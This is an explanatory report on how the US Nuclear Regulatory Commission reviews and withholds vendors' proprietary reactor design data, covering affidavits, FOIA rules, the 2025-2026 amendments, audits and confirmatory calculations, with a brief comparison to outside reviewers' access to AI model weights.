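# Reviewer Access to Proprietary Reactor Designs and Its Lessons for AI Model Weights

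## What reactor reviewers read and what vendors keep secret

In the United States, a company needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, to build or run a commercial nuclear power plant. To judge whether the design is safe, the NRC needs details such as test measurements, equations, calculations and drawings. Many of these details are valuable to the company that produced them because a competitor who had them could skip years of work, so companies submit them in confidence. The NRC publishes its decision and its reasons with the confidential passages removed, so the public has to trust the agency's judgement without being able to read all the evidence for it.

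According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* (2020), a company that wants a standard design certified must supply enough information for the agency to reach a final conclusion on every safety question the design raises. That information can include individual data points. In March 2023, NuScale Power, an Oregon company that designs small reactors, was seeking approval for a new formula that predicts when the water around its fuel will stop carrying heat away properly. The agency's reviewers wrote that they had not received the underlying spreadsheet of measured and predicted values and needed it to begin the review. NuScale's *Response to SDAA Audit Question* pointed them to a data disc that the company had sent with another letter.

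### From first talks to a license

The company that designs a reactor or its fuel is the vendor, and it owns the technical information. The applicant, which asks for the license, may be a different company. For example, Westinghouse designed the two AP1000 reactors at the Vogtle site in Georgia, and the utility Southern Nuclear operates them. Inside the NRC, "the Commission" means the five members who head the agency, and "the staff" means its employees, including the engineers who do the reviews. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), made up of outside experts who serve part-time, also advises the Commission, and the NRC describes this advice as independent of the staff. The Atomic Energy Act established the committee, so the agency cannot abolish it, but Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025 directed the NRC to reduce the committee's functions to the statutory minimum, according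 to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page.

Licensing usually starts before the company applies. The NRC has encouraged early talks since 1986, and its *Backgrounder on New Nuclear Plant Designs* (2024) lists what they should identify: unusual features, new methods of demonstrating safety, policy questions and missing research. The applicant then files a safety analysis report, which describes the design, the site and the plant's response to hypothetical accidents. The staff decide whether the application is complete enough to accept, hold public meetings near the site, question the applicant and report their findings in a safety evaluation, alongside an environmental review. The ACRS meets with the applicant and the staff throughout and reports to the Commission by letter. People whose interests the plant would affect can petition to join a hearing as full parties. If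 the findings are favourable, the NRC issues the license. Under Part 50 of its regulations, the older route, a company first obtains a construction permit and later submits the final design for an operating license. Part 52, which dates from 1989, combines the two in one license, but operation can begin only after the NRC has verified that the finished plant passed the inspections and tests named in the license.

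Several parts of this sequence changed in 2026 or were about to. On 25 March, the Commission affirmed Part 53, a voluntary alternative route that relies more on calculated accident probabilities (Campbell, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). The law requires a hearing on a construction permit even when nobody objects, and the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), effective 15 May, loosened how the agency conducts it. Hearings that opponents bring will follow new schedules and disclosure rules if the agency gives notice of the proceeding on or after 3 December 2026 (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a rule that takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by 17 December 2026. A much larger rewrite of Parts 50 and 52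 was still a proposal in July 2026, when the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Power Magazine that he wanted a final version before the Commission around the end of the year or early in the next (*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

A vendor can seek a design certification, which settles the safety of a standard design, before it has a customer or a site. The NRC staff and the ACRS review the design, the public comments, and the Commission writes the approved design into its regulations. By September 2024 the NRC had certified seven designs, two of which had expired, and certifications then lasted 15 years. A company that later applies to build a certified design refers to the certification, and nobody can reopen the settled issues in its licensing case. Every plant built to that design therefore depends on the same review, including what the reviewers read in confidence and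 what they failed to read.

A topical report does something similar for one method or component. The NRC's *General Information on Topical Reports* lists the usual criteria: the subject bears on safety, more than one plant can use the result, and one review takes less effort than many separate ones. The approved version has "-A" after its number and contains the report, the staff's questions, the vendor's answers and the safety evaluation. An application for a new plant may cite a report still under review, but the NRC must approve the report before issuing the permit or license.

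One such report shows how long it can take to review a narrow question. NuScale (2018) sent the NRC the approved edition of its topical report on two fuel equations, along with a list of the correspondence behind it. NuScale had described its test program in January 2014. In May 2016 the NRC staff planned an audit of the testing, and they reported on it that August. NuScale filed the topical report in October. The staff then sent two sets of questions, NuScale revised the report, and the NRC approved it in August 2018, 22 months after filing. The approval covered one fuel type in one reactor, within stated limits.

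### What a rival would gain

The equations in that report predict the critical heat flux, which is the rate of heating above which vapour blankets a fuel rod. Water flowing past the rod removes heat well while it boils in separate bubbles, but once vapour covers the surface, the rod's temperature jumps and its metal cladding may fail. The critical heat flux depends on the pressure, the flow, how much of the water has already turned to steam, and the exact shape of the fuel bundle. Theory alone does not predict it well enough for licensing, so vendors heat mock-up bundles, record the conditions at which the temperature jumps, and fit an equation, called a correlation, to the results.

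In the safety analysis a computer code takes the critical heat flux that the correlation predicts and divides it by the heat flux at the rod:

ratio = predicted critical heat flux ÷ actual heat flux

If the correlation were perfect, any ratio above 1 would be enough, but real tests scatter around the prediction, so the limit has to be higher. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the measured value will almost never fall below 0.85 of the predicted one. The ratio must then stay above 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.18. For "almost never," the staff's review plan accepts a 95% probability, at a 95% confidence level, that the hottest rod does not reach the dangerous kind of boiling in normal operation or in the mishaps a plant should expect.

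A reviewer who saw only the 1.18 limit could not tell whether it was right. The vendor might have tested the equation on the same points it used to fit it, or the errors might cluster on the unsafe side in one corner of the operating range. The staff's evaluation of the NuScale report has headings for both problems. During the review, NuScale added three columns to its data tables at the staff's request, including the ratio of measured to predicted values. The staff had explained that without these columns they could not conclude that the coefficients and the limit came from an appropriate database and appropriate methods.

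The same tables would be valuable to a competitor. Reyes (2014), NuScale's chief technology officer, argued this in *Affidavit of Jose N. Reyes, Jr.*, the kind of sworn statement that accompanies a request for secrecy. He wrote that the test conditions, test requirements and resulting data had cost the company heavily, and that publishing them would give rivals the benefit without the expense. A competitor with similar fuel could fit its own correlation to NuScale's data points and avoid much of a test program. Even the list of conditions would help, since it shows what an experienced team thought worth measuring.

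GE Hitachi, which designs boiling water reactors, uses computer codes to simulate how its plants behave in accidents and sudden disturbances. In one affidavit, it counts the cost of getting these codes approved together with the cost of developing them. If the results were published, a rival could benefit without having the code, by running its own program on the same case and comparing the answers. GE Hitachi raises this concern when it objects to competitors using its results to "normalize or verify their own process".

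Dimensions and component details save a competitor design work, because the designers chose each figure in a finished drawing after trying and rejecting alternatives. GE Hitachi has claimed secrecy for preliminary design information on the systems and components of the BWRX-300, a small reactor. The claim also covers the acceptance criteria the company meant to use in the safety analysis, which would show a competitor what standard GE Hitachi expected the regulator to accept.

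Westinghouse sorts its secrets into six types, which Ewing (2025), in *List of VEGP 3&4 UFSAR Figures and Sections Containing Security-Related Information*, set out in an affidavit for the Vogtle plant:

- distinguishing features of a process, component or method
- supporting data, test data among them
- information that would cut a competitor's costs in design, manufacture or licensing
- prices, production capacity and commercial strategy
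- development plans
- ideas that the company may want to patent

The harm he describes mostly involves paperwork. He says competitors could sell similar technical justifications and licensing services, and others could use Westinghouse's material to meet NRC requirements without paying for the right to use it.

All of these statements come from the owners, who have reason to claim that their secrets are valuable, and none of them gives a price. Reyes concedes that the exact value is hard to quantify, and GE Hitachi writes much the same. The general claim is still believable, because test programs and regulatory reviews are expensive and a rival with the results could avoid part of both. It is less clear that every passage marked proprietary needs protection.

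The public gets the non-proprietary version, a copy with the secret passages removed. GE Hitachi's *BWRX-300 Reactor Pressure Vessel Isolation and Overpressure Protection* (2021) marks missing text with an empty pair of double brackets. The NRC strongly encourages vendors to supply such a copy for topical reports, but noted in 2022 that its rule on withholding information did not require one.

### Material withheld for other reasons

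Proprietary information is secret because its release would hurt a business. Other material in a reactor file is secret, whatever its commercial value, because its release could help someone attack a plant or spread nuclear technology, and different rules apply to it. Ewing's affidavit accompanies a list of everything withheld from one edition of the Vogtle safety analysis report. The list marks all 34 pages of one appendix as proprietary and well over a hundred other entries, nearly all of them sheets of figures, as security-related. The NRC's *Protection of Sensitive Information* (2025) explains that a company must file an affidavit to protect commercial secrets, while the agency protects information about a plant's physical and cyber security without one.

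Safeguards information is a stricter category, created by Congress in the Atomic Energy Act. It covers detailed security measures against theft and sabotage, such as the guard force's response plans. It is unclassified, but a reader normally needs a background check and a demonstrated need to know. Classified information concerns national security and requires a clearance. Most of what the NRC reads about a commercial power reactor is not classified, though that could change in some cases. In October 2026 the agency finalized a rule that lets applicants reuse test data from Department of Energy and Department of Defense reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that opponents objected that some of the data might carry classification restrictions and so escape independent civilian oversight. The NRC responded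 that it would still conduct independent reviews.

Export controls restrict information according to who receives it. The Department of Energy's regulations, 10 CFR Part 810, restrict the transfer of nuclear technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals, so an American engineer may be allowed to read a page that a foreign colleague in the same office may not. Several restrictions can also cover one document. The full version of NuScale's 2018 report contains export-controlled content and secrets belonging to both NuScale and the fuel company Framatome. If NuScale gave up its claim, Framatome's claim and the export controls would still keep parts of the report from the public.

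### The law behind the secrecy

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person or company. In his affidavit, Reyes relied on this exemption and on the NRC's own withholding rule, 10 CFR 2.390. In March 2026, the NRC's *Freedom of Information Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) revised the agency's regulations for handling information requests.

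Courts used to ask whether release would cause the owner substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Commercial information now counts as confidential at least when the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. Ewing notes in his affidavit that an owner no longer has to show substantial harm, but he still argues that release would cause it.

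Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold a document but does not require it to. That requirement comes largely from the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, a criminal statute. A federal employee who, without legal authority, discloses trade secrets or similar business information learned on the job faces a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. An NRC engineer who passes a vendor's test data to a competitor therefore risks prosecution. The act generally does not cover a private expert who reads the same data, so the owner has to rely on a contract or a court-like order instead.

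Reviewers of artificial intelligence face a similar problem with model weights, the numbers that training adjusts to make a model perform well. A large model has billions of them. Outside reviewers can learn something about whether a model is dangerous by sending it prompts and reading the answers. To answer some questions, though, they need to examine the computations inside the model, and developers differ in how much of this they allow. Developers have commercial reasons for caution, as reactor vendors do, and also a security reason, since a thief could retrain a copied model to remove its safeguards. The public again has to rely on findings it cannot check. Leaked weights can be used much sooner than leaked reactor data. Anyone with suitable computers can run a copied model the same day, while a rival who obtains a fuel correlation still has to design, license and build a reactor.

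## How a vendor's request for secrecy is made and decided

A company that wants the NRC to keep commercial information from the public must request this when it files the document, following the procedure in 10 CFR 2.390. Under that regulation, the NRC makes its final records public, including its correspondence with companies about licenses, unless the material falls into one of nine categories or the agency finds a compelling reason to withhold it. The categories largely repeat the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, and the fourth matches Exemption 4.

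The NRC amended this regulation in November 2025 and issued further amendments in August 2026. eCFR's *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding*, the government's online text of the rule, gives the wording in force on 16 July 2026, which includes the November changes but not the August ones. Under that wording, a request has four stages: the company marks the document, a company official signs an affidavit, the NRC decides whether the information is confidential, and it then decides whether to withhold it.

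### Marking the pages

The company marks the first page of the document and every later page that contains material it wants withheld, either at the top or with a watermark across the page. The word "proprietary" is enough. Beside each passage, the company also states the ground for withholding it, such as "trade secret". If the claim covers a whole page, the ground can go with the mark at the top.

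A company that forgets to mark a document can lose the secret, because the NRC has no duty to search unmarked documents for material that might qualify and may put them on its website. The owner therefore has a strong reason to mark everything that might be valuable and less reason to hold back, since the regulation contains no penalty for claiming too much. At worst, the NRC refuses the request and publishes the passage.

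The marks are the company's own and are not part of any federal labelling system. In 2021 the NRC was preparing to adopt Controlled Unclassified Information, a government-wide set of labels for sensitive material that is not classified. Mondaq's *SUNSI You Later* reports that the NRC staff considered changing the marking rules in 2.390 to match and decided against it. The staff thought the federal labels might confuse companies, and that the agency could run the new system without companies using them.

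The regulation also requires the vendor to put the secret material in a separate document as far as possible. This is easy for a spreadsheet of test results but harder for a technical report with secret numbers in the middle of sentences. For such a report, the vendor can file the complete text along with a public copy that has the secret material removed. Readers of a public copy like GE Hitachi's, which has empty brackets, can tell from the surrounding words that the vendor stated, for example, a pressure or a time, but they cannot see the value.

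### The affidavit

An affidavit must accompany the request unless the NRC waives the requirement. Under the July 2026 wording, it has to contain:

- the document, or the part of it, that the company wants withheld
- the official position of the person signing
- the legal ground for withholding
- a specific statement of the harm that publication would cause
- the location of every passage the company wants withheld

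For commercial information, paragraph (b)(1)(iii) also requires a full statement of the reason for withholding. The statement must specifically address each consideration the NRC will use to decide whether the information is confidential.

The signer must be an officer or senior manager whom the company has specifically assigned to review the information and authorized to request secrecy for it. An engineer cannot sign merely because they wrote the report and know it best. The requirement makes one senior, named person answerable for the claim.

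The owner of the information signs the affidavit, even if another company files the document. At Vogtle, for example, the affidavit for the withheld design material sets out the claims of Westinghouse, the vendor. The rule makes sense because a utility cannot easily know whether a vendor has shown the same figures to other customers or published them abroad. NuScale's 2018 topical report also contained Framatome's secrets, so under this rule each company had to sign an affidavit for its own information.

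An affidavit can itself contain secrets, because a good explanation of why a number is valuable may reveal part of it. The signer marks those passages too.

### How NuScale filled one in

Jose Reyes signed an affidavit under these requirements for NuScale in 2014. As chief technology officer, he was senior enough to sign. He cited Exemption 4 and 2.390 as the legal basis and argued that disclosure would harm NuScale because rivals would get its test data without paying for the tests.

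In 2014 the regulation also required the NRC to consider whether publication was likely to cause substantial harm to the owner's competitive position, but the NRC has since removed this requirement. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025), an analysis by a law firm that advises nuclear companies, reproduces the deleted text. Under that text, the NRC had to take into account the information's value to the owner, the effort or money the owner had spent developing it, and how easily others could properly obtain or duplicate it.

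Reyes's argument fits that text closely. He covered the money spent and the value, though he put no figure on the value. His argument also implies that the data would be hard to duplicate, because a rival would have to run its own tests. Because the affidavit gave reasons, an NRC official reading it could disagree with any of them. The official might know, for instance, that a university had published similar measurements, or that no competitor used fuel of a similar shape.

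A company can claim secrecy for individual passages in a document. The affidavit has to give the location of every secret passage, so an official can check whether the stated reason fits each one. Heavy spending on a test program is a good reason to withhold a table of measured values, but a poor reason to withhold a sentence explaining what critical heat flux is. A company can also claim secrecy for a whole page or document, as Westinghouse did for the 34-page appendix at Vogtle, and the official then has to separate the secret material from the rest.

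### Deciding whether the information is confidential

The regulation assigns the decisions to the Commission. The initial one is whether the material really is a trade secret or confidential commercial or financial information. Paragraph (b)(4) now lists four considerations:

1. whether the owner has kept the information in confidence
2. whether owners customarily keep this type of information in confidence and, unless the company supplied it voluntarily, whether they have a rational basis for doing so
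3. whether the company sent it to the NRC in confidence and the NRC received it in confidence
4. whether the information is available in public sources

If NuScale had shown its test data at an open conference, the claim would fail on the first and last of these. The company largely satisfies the third by following the marking procedure. The second depends on the industry's habits as well as the company's own conduct, and under the "rational basis" requirement a company cannot rely on habit alone. The exception for voluntary information should matter little in licensing, where a company mostly files what the NRC requires.

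These considerations are about how people have treated the information, and none directly measures what the owner would lose if the NRC published it. Most of the evidence also comes from the owner. An official can search the public literature for a copy of a figure, but has no simple way to find out whether the owner showed it to a customer without a confidentiality agreement.

### Weighing secrecy against the public's right to know

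Before keeping confidential information secret, the NRC must also decide under paragraph (b)(5) whether the public's right to know the basis and effects of the proposed action outweighs the company's "demonstrated concern for protection of a competitive position" (July 2026 wording). Because the public's right has to outweigh that concern, an even balance seems to favour secrecy.

The regulation doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get, and it gives no examples of cases in which the public's interest should prevail. The weighing is especially difficult in reactor reviews because the most informative evidence for the public is often also what rivals most want, as with NuScale's fuel test data. A general description of the method is much safer to publish but correspondingly less useful for checking the result.

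Nobody at this stage has the job of arguing for disclosure, either. The company supplies an affidavit explaining why the material should stay secret, and the regulation has no step at which the NRC invites outsiders to respond. The agency has to represent the public's interest itself while also making the decision. The NRC can still let particular people, such as the parties to a hearing, read a withheld document under a confidentiality order, which lowers the stakes.

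The NRC returns to the applicant any document that it considers irrelevant or unnecessary to its work. A company therefore cannot use the agency to store confidential material that has no bearing on any decision.

### Approval, refusal and taking a document back

If the NRC grants the request, it notifies the company. If it refuses, it must give the company written reasons and a date, a reasonable time later, when the document will appear on its website. This gives the company time to contest the decision. The regulation doesn't require written reasons for granting a request, even though doing so withholds information from the public.

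The NRC does not return a document after refusing to withhold it. A company that expects a refusal has to ask for the document back beforehand, and paragraph (c)(3) restricts that option as well. The NRC will return a document that a company wants to withdraw unless:

- it forms part of the basis of an official decision, such as a license or a new regulation
- it is in material that an NRC advisory committee received or that someone prepared for one
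- someone revealed or relied on it in an open Commission meeting
- someone has requested it under the Freedom of Information Act
- the NRC's Office of Investigations obtained it in an investigation

If NuScale had asked the NRC in September 2018 to return its test data, a month after the agency approved its two fuel equations, the NRC would have refused because it had based the approval on those data. If companies could take such data back, they could win an approval and then remove the evidence for it. If a fuel problem then appeared ten years later, NRC staff would still have their written findings but could not check them against the measurements.

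The condition about advisory committees can apply much earlier. Because the ACRS takes part throughout a review, a company may be unable to withdraw a document once it goes to the committee, even if the staff have not yet reached any conclusion. The company therefore has to decide before submitting the document whether it can accept a permanent copy in the government's files.

If the NRC has granted the withholding request, it keeps the document confidential in its files but may copy and distribute it as far as its official work requires. The restriction on withdrawal applies only to documents that a company has submitted. When the staff read papers in a company's own files, as they can during an audit, the company still has the papers and so has nothing to withdraw.

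The rate at which the NRC refuses secrecy requests would show how much the balancing test matters in practice. The regulation does not require the NRC to publish that rate, or to count how often it releases information it has found to be confidential. The rule's wording is compatible with frequent releases, which would make every filing a real risk for the vendor, or with very rare ones, which would make the test mainly a deterrent to claiming too much.

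### The November 2025 amendment

The Commission approved the earlier of the two amendments on 18 November 2025, and it took effect on 26 November, the day the NRC published it. The NRC's *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025) deleted paragraph (b)(4)(v), the consideration about substantial harm to the owner's competitive position. The NRC said it did so because the Supreme Court had rejected this test in *Argus Leader*.

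The NRC expected the change to save companies a little work, though it did not try to put a dollar value on the savings, and it reported no disadvantages. Companies could still describe the harm voluntarily. The agency did not invite public comment because it classed the change as internal procedure. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025), which records the Commission's vote, likewise states that the action will not impinge on anyone's substantive rights.

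Morgan Lewis was less sure that the change was purely procedural. The firm noted that the revision appeared to affect the public interest to some degree, yet the NRC had bypassed public comment. It also advised companies not to read too much into the deletion, because the affidavit still had to contain a specific statement of harm and the balancing test still referred to competitive position. A company might therefore want to keep explaining the competitive harm, particularly if the harm was not obvious or the explanation would take little effort.

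### The ten-year limit on confidentiality claims

A separate rule on Freedom of Information Act requests to the NRC, effective 6 March 2026, put a time limit on some claims. It requires companies to make a good-faith effort to mark the material they consider protected by Exemption 4, either when they submit it or within a reasonable time afterwards. These designations expire ten years after submission unless the company requests and justifies a longer period.

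The information does not automatically become public when the designation expires. Somebody still has to request the record, and the information may still qualify for Exemption 4. But expiry does affect whether the company is notified of a request. While a good-faith designation is in force, the NRC generally has to notify the company when a request arrives. Afterward, the duty to notify depends on whether the NRC itself has reason to believe that the material may be protected.

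A company that receives a notice has 30 calendar days to object in writing and must give all its grounds. If it misses the deadline, the NRC treats it as having no objection. If the NRC decides to release the information over an objection, it must explain why, describe what it will release and wait at least another 30 days. The NRC does not have to give notice in some cases, such as when it has already determined that the information is exempt or when the information is lawfully public.

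Ten years is short for reactor licensing, because a designation that a vendor made during design review could expire well before a 15-year certification did, while utilities could still order the design. If the limit applies to older filings, the designation on the material that Reyes swore to in 2014 expired in 2024 unless NuScale obtained an extension. The NRC wrote that the new rule applies to future information requests, which suggests it covers new requests for old documents. The section on business information has no separate provision for designations that predate the rule.

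The ten-year limit also does not match 2.390, which sets no end date for a decision to withhold. A vendor could have a valid 2.390 decision from 2015 and an expired designation under the information-request rule for the same pages. The vendor would be wise to request an extension before the ten years are up. The request would at least make it explain why old data still deserve protection, which 2.390 does not require after the original decision.

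### The August 2026 amendment

On 11 August 2026 the NRC published a rule that would remove most of the language on harm that the November amendment had kept. The NRC explained that it wanted to stop requiring "unnecessary information regarding potential harm, competitive or otherwise". The rule deletes the statement of harm from what an affidavit must contain. It also replaces "competitive position" with "identified information" in the balancing test, and makes a matching change to the statement of policy in paragraph (b)(2).

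| Provision of 10 CFR 2.390 | Before 26 November 2025 | From 26 November 2025 | Under the August 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive harm as a consideration, (b)(4)(v) | Included | Removed | Removed |
| Specific statement of harm in the affidavit, (b)(1)(ii) | Required | Required | Not required |
| Company's interest in the balancing test, (b)(5) | Protecting "a competitive position" | Protecting "a competitive position" | Protecting "the identified information" |
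| Full statement of the reason for withholding, (b)(1)(iii) | Required | Required | Required |

The NRC used a direct final rule, a procedure for changes that an agency expects nobody to oppose. The rule takes effect automatically unless someone sends a significant adverse comment, meaning one that gives a reason serious enough to need a substantive answer, such as a challenge to the rule's premise. If one arrives, the NRC withdraws the rule and answers the comment in a later final rule, based on a proposal it published on the same day as the direct final rule. Comments were due by 10 September 2026, and the rule was due to take effect on 26 October 2026 (NRC, 2026).

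It is unclear whether the rule took effect on that date, because no confirmation or withdrawal has been found. The NRC's *Effective Dates for Sections of Title 10* (2026) does not list it, but the agency last updated that page on 27 August, before the comment period closed. The page shows that the NRC confirmed several other direct final rules earlier in the year, but that is weak evidence about this one, since a list of effective dates would leave out rules the agency withdrew completely.

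The NRC could also confirm part of the August rule and withdraw the rest. The rule covers several unrelated subjects, including advisory committees and security clearances, and people might have objected to only one of them. The NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026) records that the agency split a different direct final rule in this way in January. Until it has the NRC's notice of confirmation or withdrawal, a company preparing an affidavit would be safer including the statement of harm, which the August rule would still allow.

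### Has the balance changed?

The NRC described the August changes as administrative and wrote that they maintain its longstanding balance between protecting commercial information and openness. The balancing test remains in the regulation, and the public's side of it is worded as before, but the changes altered the company's side and the evidence the company must supply.

The NRC justified both amendments by citing *Argus Leader*. The case fits the November amendment well, since the decision and paragraph (b)(4) both deal with what makes commercial information confidential. But the balancing test comes later, once the NRC has found the information confidential and must decide whether to withhold it. An agency can accept that harm is not part of the definition of "confidential" and still want to consider harm before making that decision. If publishing a table would do its owner almost no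 harm, that is a good reason to publish it.

The new wording also makes the company's interest vaguer. If a company is concerned about its competitive position, an official can ask how publication would help its rivals. A concern about "identified information" could be almost anything the company fears from publication, possibly including embarrassment over a bad test result. The NRC did not say it intended to protect companies from embarrassment, and an official could give that concern little weight, but the old wording excluded it more clearly.

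The best reply on the NRC's behalf is that paragraph (b)(1)(iii) is unchanged. A company must still give a full statement of its reason for wanting secrecy, and it is hard to see how a vendor could do that without mentioning its competitors. But the only topics the statement must address specifically are the considerations in (b)(4), which no longer include competitive harm. A company could write that it has kept the data confidential, that vendors customarily do so, that it sent the data in confidence and that nobody has published them, and then argue that this is its full reason.

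The "rational basis" requirement partly makes up for the deleted one. A vendor that has to explain why the industry keeps test data secret will probably say that tests are expensive and rivals would benefit. But that explanation covers a type of information, while the deleted requirement asked for the harm from releasing the particular information in the document. For a data table like NuScale's, a general statement about the cost of testing would justify keeping the whole table secret. It would not help an official decide whether publishing only the ratios of measured to predicted values, without the conditions of each test, would give a rival anything useful.

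The practical loss may still be small, because the statements of harm in existing affidavits tend to be general, as those from NuScale and GE Hitachi are. If companies copied most of them as standard paragraphs from one filing to the next, the NRC learned little from them. Even a standard paragraph had some value, however, because a senior company official had to sign a claim of harm, and others could dispute that claim.

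How much changes will depend on how the NRC treats an affidavit that doesn't explain the harm. The balancing test still refers to a "demonstrated" concern. An official who took that word seriously could refuse a request that showed only that the company had kept the information secret, and vendors would soon go back to explaining the harm. If officials instead accept confidentiality as sufficient proof of the concern, the company will have met its side of the test before the weighing begins.

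## How agency staff review documents they cannot publish

NRC staff can read every page of a document that the agency has agreed to withhold from the public, and they can base their findings on it. They also read a good deal of material that the company never submits. Later readers can trace a submitted report more easily because it stays in the government's records. If an engineer only read a calculation on the company's website, those records may contain just its title and a date.

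A report by Kairos Power, a California company designing a reactor cooled by molten fluoride salt, is an example of what the staff have to check. It describes a method for calculating the source term, the amount and type of radioactive material that would escape in an accident. Kairos calls the method "mechanistic" because it models the physical processes that hold the material back instead of assuming a standard release. The ACRS discussed the report on 30 November 2021. According to the Federal Register's *691st Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2021), the committee could close part of that session to protect proprietary information.

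In outline, a calculation of this kind is a chain of multiplications:

release = amount in the fuel × fraction leaving the fuel × fraction leaving the salt × fraction leaving the building

Suppose, with invented figures, that the fuel holds 1,000,000 units of caesium. One part in 10,000 leaves the fuel, one part in 100 of that leaves the salt, and half of what leaves the salt leaves the building, so the release is 0.5 units. If the true fraction leaving the fuel is ten times larger, so is the release. A reviewer therefore has to know where the fractions came from, and the vendor may have paid for years of tests to measure them.

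### Two copies of one report

The simplest way for the staff to see proprietary information is for the company to file it, usually in a complete version and a public one. Vendors often mark these in the report number as P for proprietary and NP for non-proprietary. For example, an audit plan the NRC (2025) released in September 2025 concerns a Westinghouse fuel report numbered WCAP-18951-P/NP. The complete version goes on the docket, the official record of the application, so the staff can cite it in their findings and check it again years later.

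The public cannot compare the two copies, but an invented sentence shows how they differ. The full copy might read, "At 1,600 °C, one caesium atom in 10,000 leaves the fuel." The public copy would read, "At (blank) °C, one caesium atom in (blank) leaves the fuel." Readers of the public copy learn that the vendor considered caesium and that its release depends on temperature. They can't tell whether the figure is cautious, or whether the vendor tested the fuel at temperatures as high as an accident would produce.

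Removing one number may not be enough to protect it. If the public copy of the caesium example left out only the fraction leaving the fuel, a rival could recover it by division: 0.5 ÷ (1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.0001. The vendor would have to remove at least one other figure, perhaps the final release, the figure people living near the plant would most like to see. Vendors therefore have a legitimate reason to remove figures that look harmless on their own. Officials also find it harder to spot excessive claims, because they have to work out what a competitor could calculate from the figures left in.

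### Reading files that stay with the company

A company's engineers produce many calculations and procedures that its application only summarizes. In a regulatory audit, agency staff examine this material while the company keeps it. The NRC's *Regulatory Audits* (2019), the instruction that reviewers follow, gives audits three purposes: to understand the application better, to verify information, and to identify what the company still needs to put on the docket. It encourages staff to use audits as often as appropriate. This appears to be the latest edition, although it has a certification date of October 2024. The NRC still uses audits, and in April 2026 it released a plan for auditing a report by the fuel company GNF (NRC, 2026).

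The team leader starts an audit with a written plan that names the team, the subjects and the documents the staff want to see. The team can include contractors and employees of other agencies. The NRC is supposed to issue the plan at least 14 days before the audit, or as early as practicable, and to publish a copy with the secrets removed. Outsiders may still get very little notice. The NRC's *September 17-18, 2025, Audit Plan for Framatome Topical Report ANP-10300* (2025) became public on 16 September, the day before the audit. The NRC generally doesn't hold an audit's opening and closing briefings as public meetings, so earlier notice would not have let outsiders attend.

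The team may visit a plant, a vendor's offices or a contractor's site, or it may work through an online portal that serves as an electronic reading room. The NRC sends the company a formal request naming the people who may have access. The company puts the documents on the portal and must prevent NRC staff and their contractors from downloading, copying or storing them.

The restriction on saving copies protects the company and also affects the documents' legal status. If an NRC engineer saved a copy, it could become a federal record that the agency had to keep. Someone could also request it under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers any document an employee has at the time of the request, whether or not it is on the docket. Exemption 4 might still protect the copy, but the company would have to rely on that exemption. Staff avoid this issue by viewing the document only in the portal.

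The staff can take a document away in unusual circumstances, for instance if having it immediately would help resolve a significant safety problem or speed up the review. The team leader has to decide that the request is reasonable and get the company's permission, and the company can first mark the document as proprietary. Staff cannot borrow material informally, so a reviewer who needs more time with a data file or a computer code must work on it at the audit location or ask the company to file it.

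After the audit, the team writes a summary, which goes on the docket within 90 days or before the decision the audit supports, whichever comes first. It lists the team, the company employees who took part in substantive discussions, the documents examined and any issues still open. Each document's entry should give enough detail, such as its title, date and revision number, for the company to find it again. The team may record facts and observations in the summary but should not make final safety findings. If the summary contains secrets, the team also prepares a public version.

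Reviewers can destroy their own notes and drafts once they have used them in a finished document, unless other rules make the papers official records. For example, notes that a reviewer circulated to colleagues for official purposes must go into the file if they contain unique information that helps explain the decision. If someone has requested a hearing or might do so, the staff should keep all their communications with the company.

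### Requests for additional information

When the staff need something on the docket, they can send the company a written request for additional information. The NRC's *NRR Office Instruction LIC-115, Revision 1* (2021) tells reviewers to do this when they need the answer to support a finding of reasonable assurance of safety. Requests typically deal with information that is missing, incomplete, inconsistent or unclear. In its audit of spent-fuel licensing, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2021) said a request is necessary when the information is not in the original submission or other correspondence on the docket and the staff cannot reasonably infer it from what they have.

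A reviewer of the hypothetical caesium calculation might ask in writing for the number of fuel samples tested, the highest temperature reached and the result for each sample. The vendor could submit a proprietary answer and a public version of it, and outsiders could see from the question and the public version what had worried the staff. A written request therefore leaves a better record than a conversation during an audit, but it takes longer. Staff who have already seen the underlying calculations in an audit can also ask for exactly the table they need.

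NuScale's topical report on its two fuel equations went through most of this sequence. The staff conducted their audit before NuScale filed the report and sent written questions afterwards. The full copy on the docket included the measurements, so the NRC could later check its approval against them. The audit helped the staff learn about the tests, but they didn't have to rely on their memory of it to approve the report.

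### Checking results with the NRC's own codes

For some results, the staff run confirmatory calculations, modelling the same case with a computer code that the vendor did not write. These can catch errors that a careful reading of the vendor's calculation might miss, such as a mistake in the vendor's code or a process the code leaves out that matters in a particular accident. The NRC's codes include TRACE, which simulates the flow of water and steam through a reactor, and MELCOR, which Sandia National Laboratories develops for the agency to simulate severe accidents and the resulting releases of radioactive material.

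The two results don't have to match. Suppose the vendor in the caesium example calculates a release of 0.5 units, the staff calculate 0.7, and the limit is 5. The staff's result is 40% higher, but both are far below the limit, so the staff could reasonably accept the vendor's conclusion. If the staff had calculated 6, they would have to find out why the results differed before giving approval, and the error might be in their own model.

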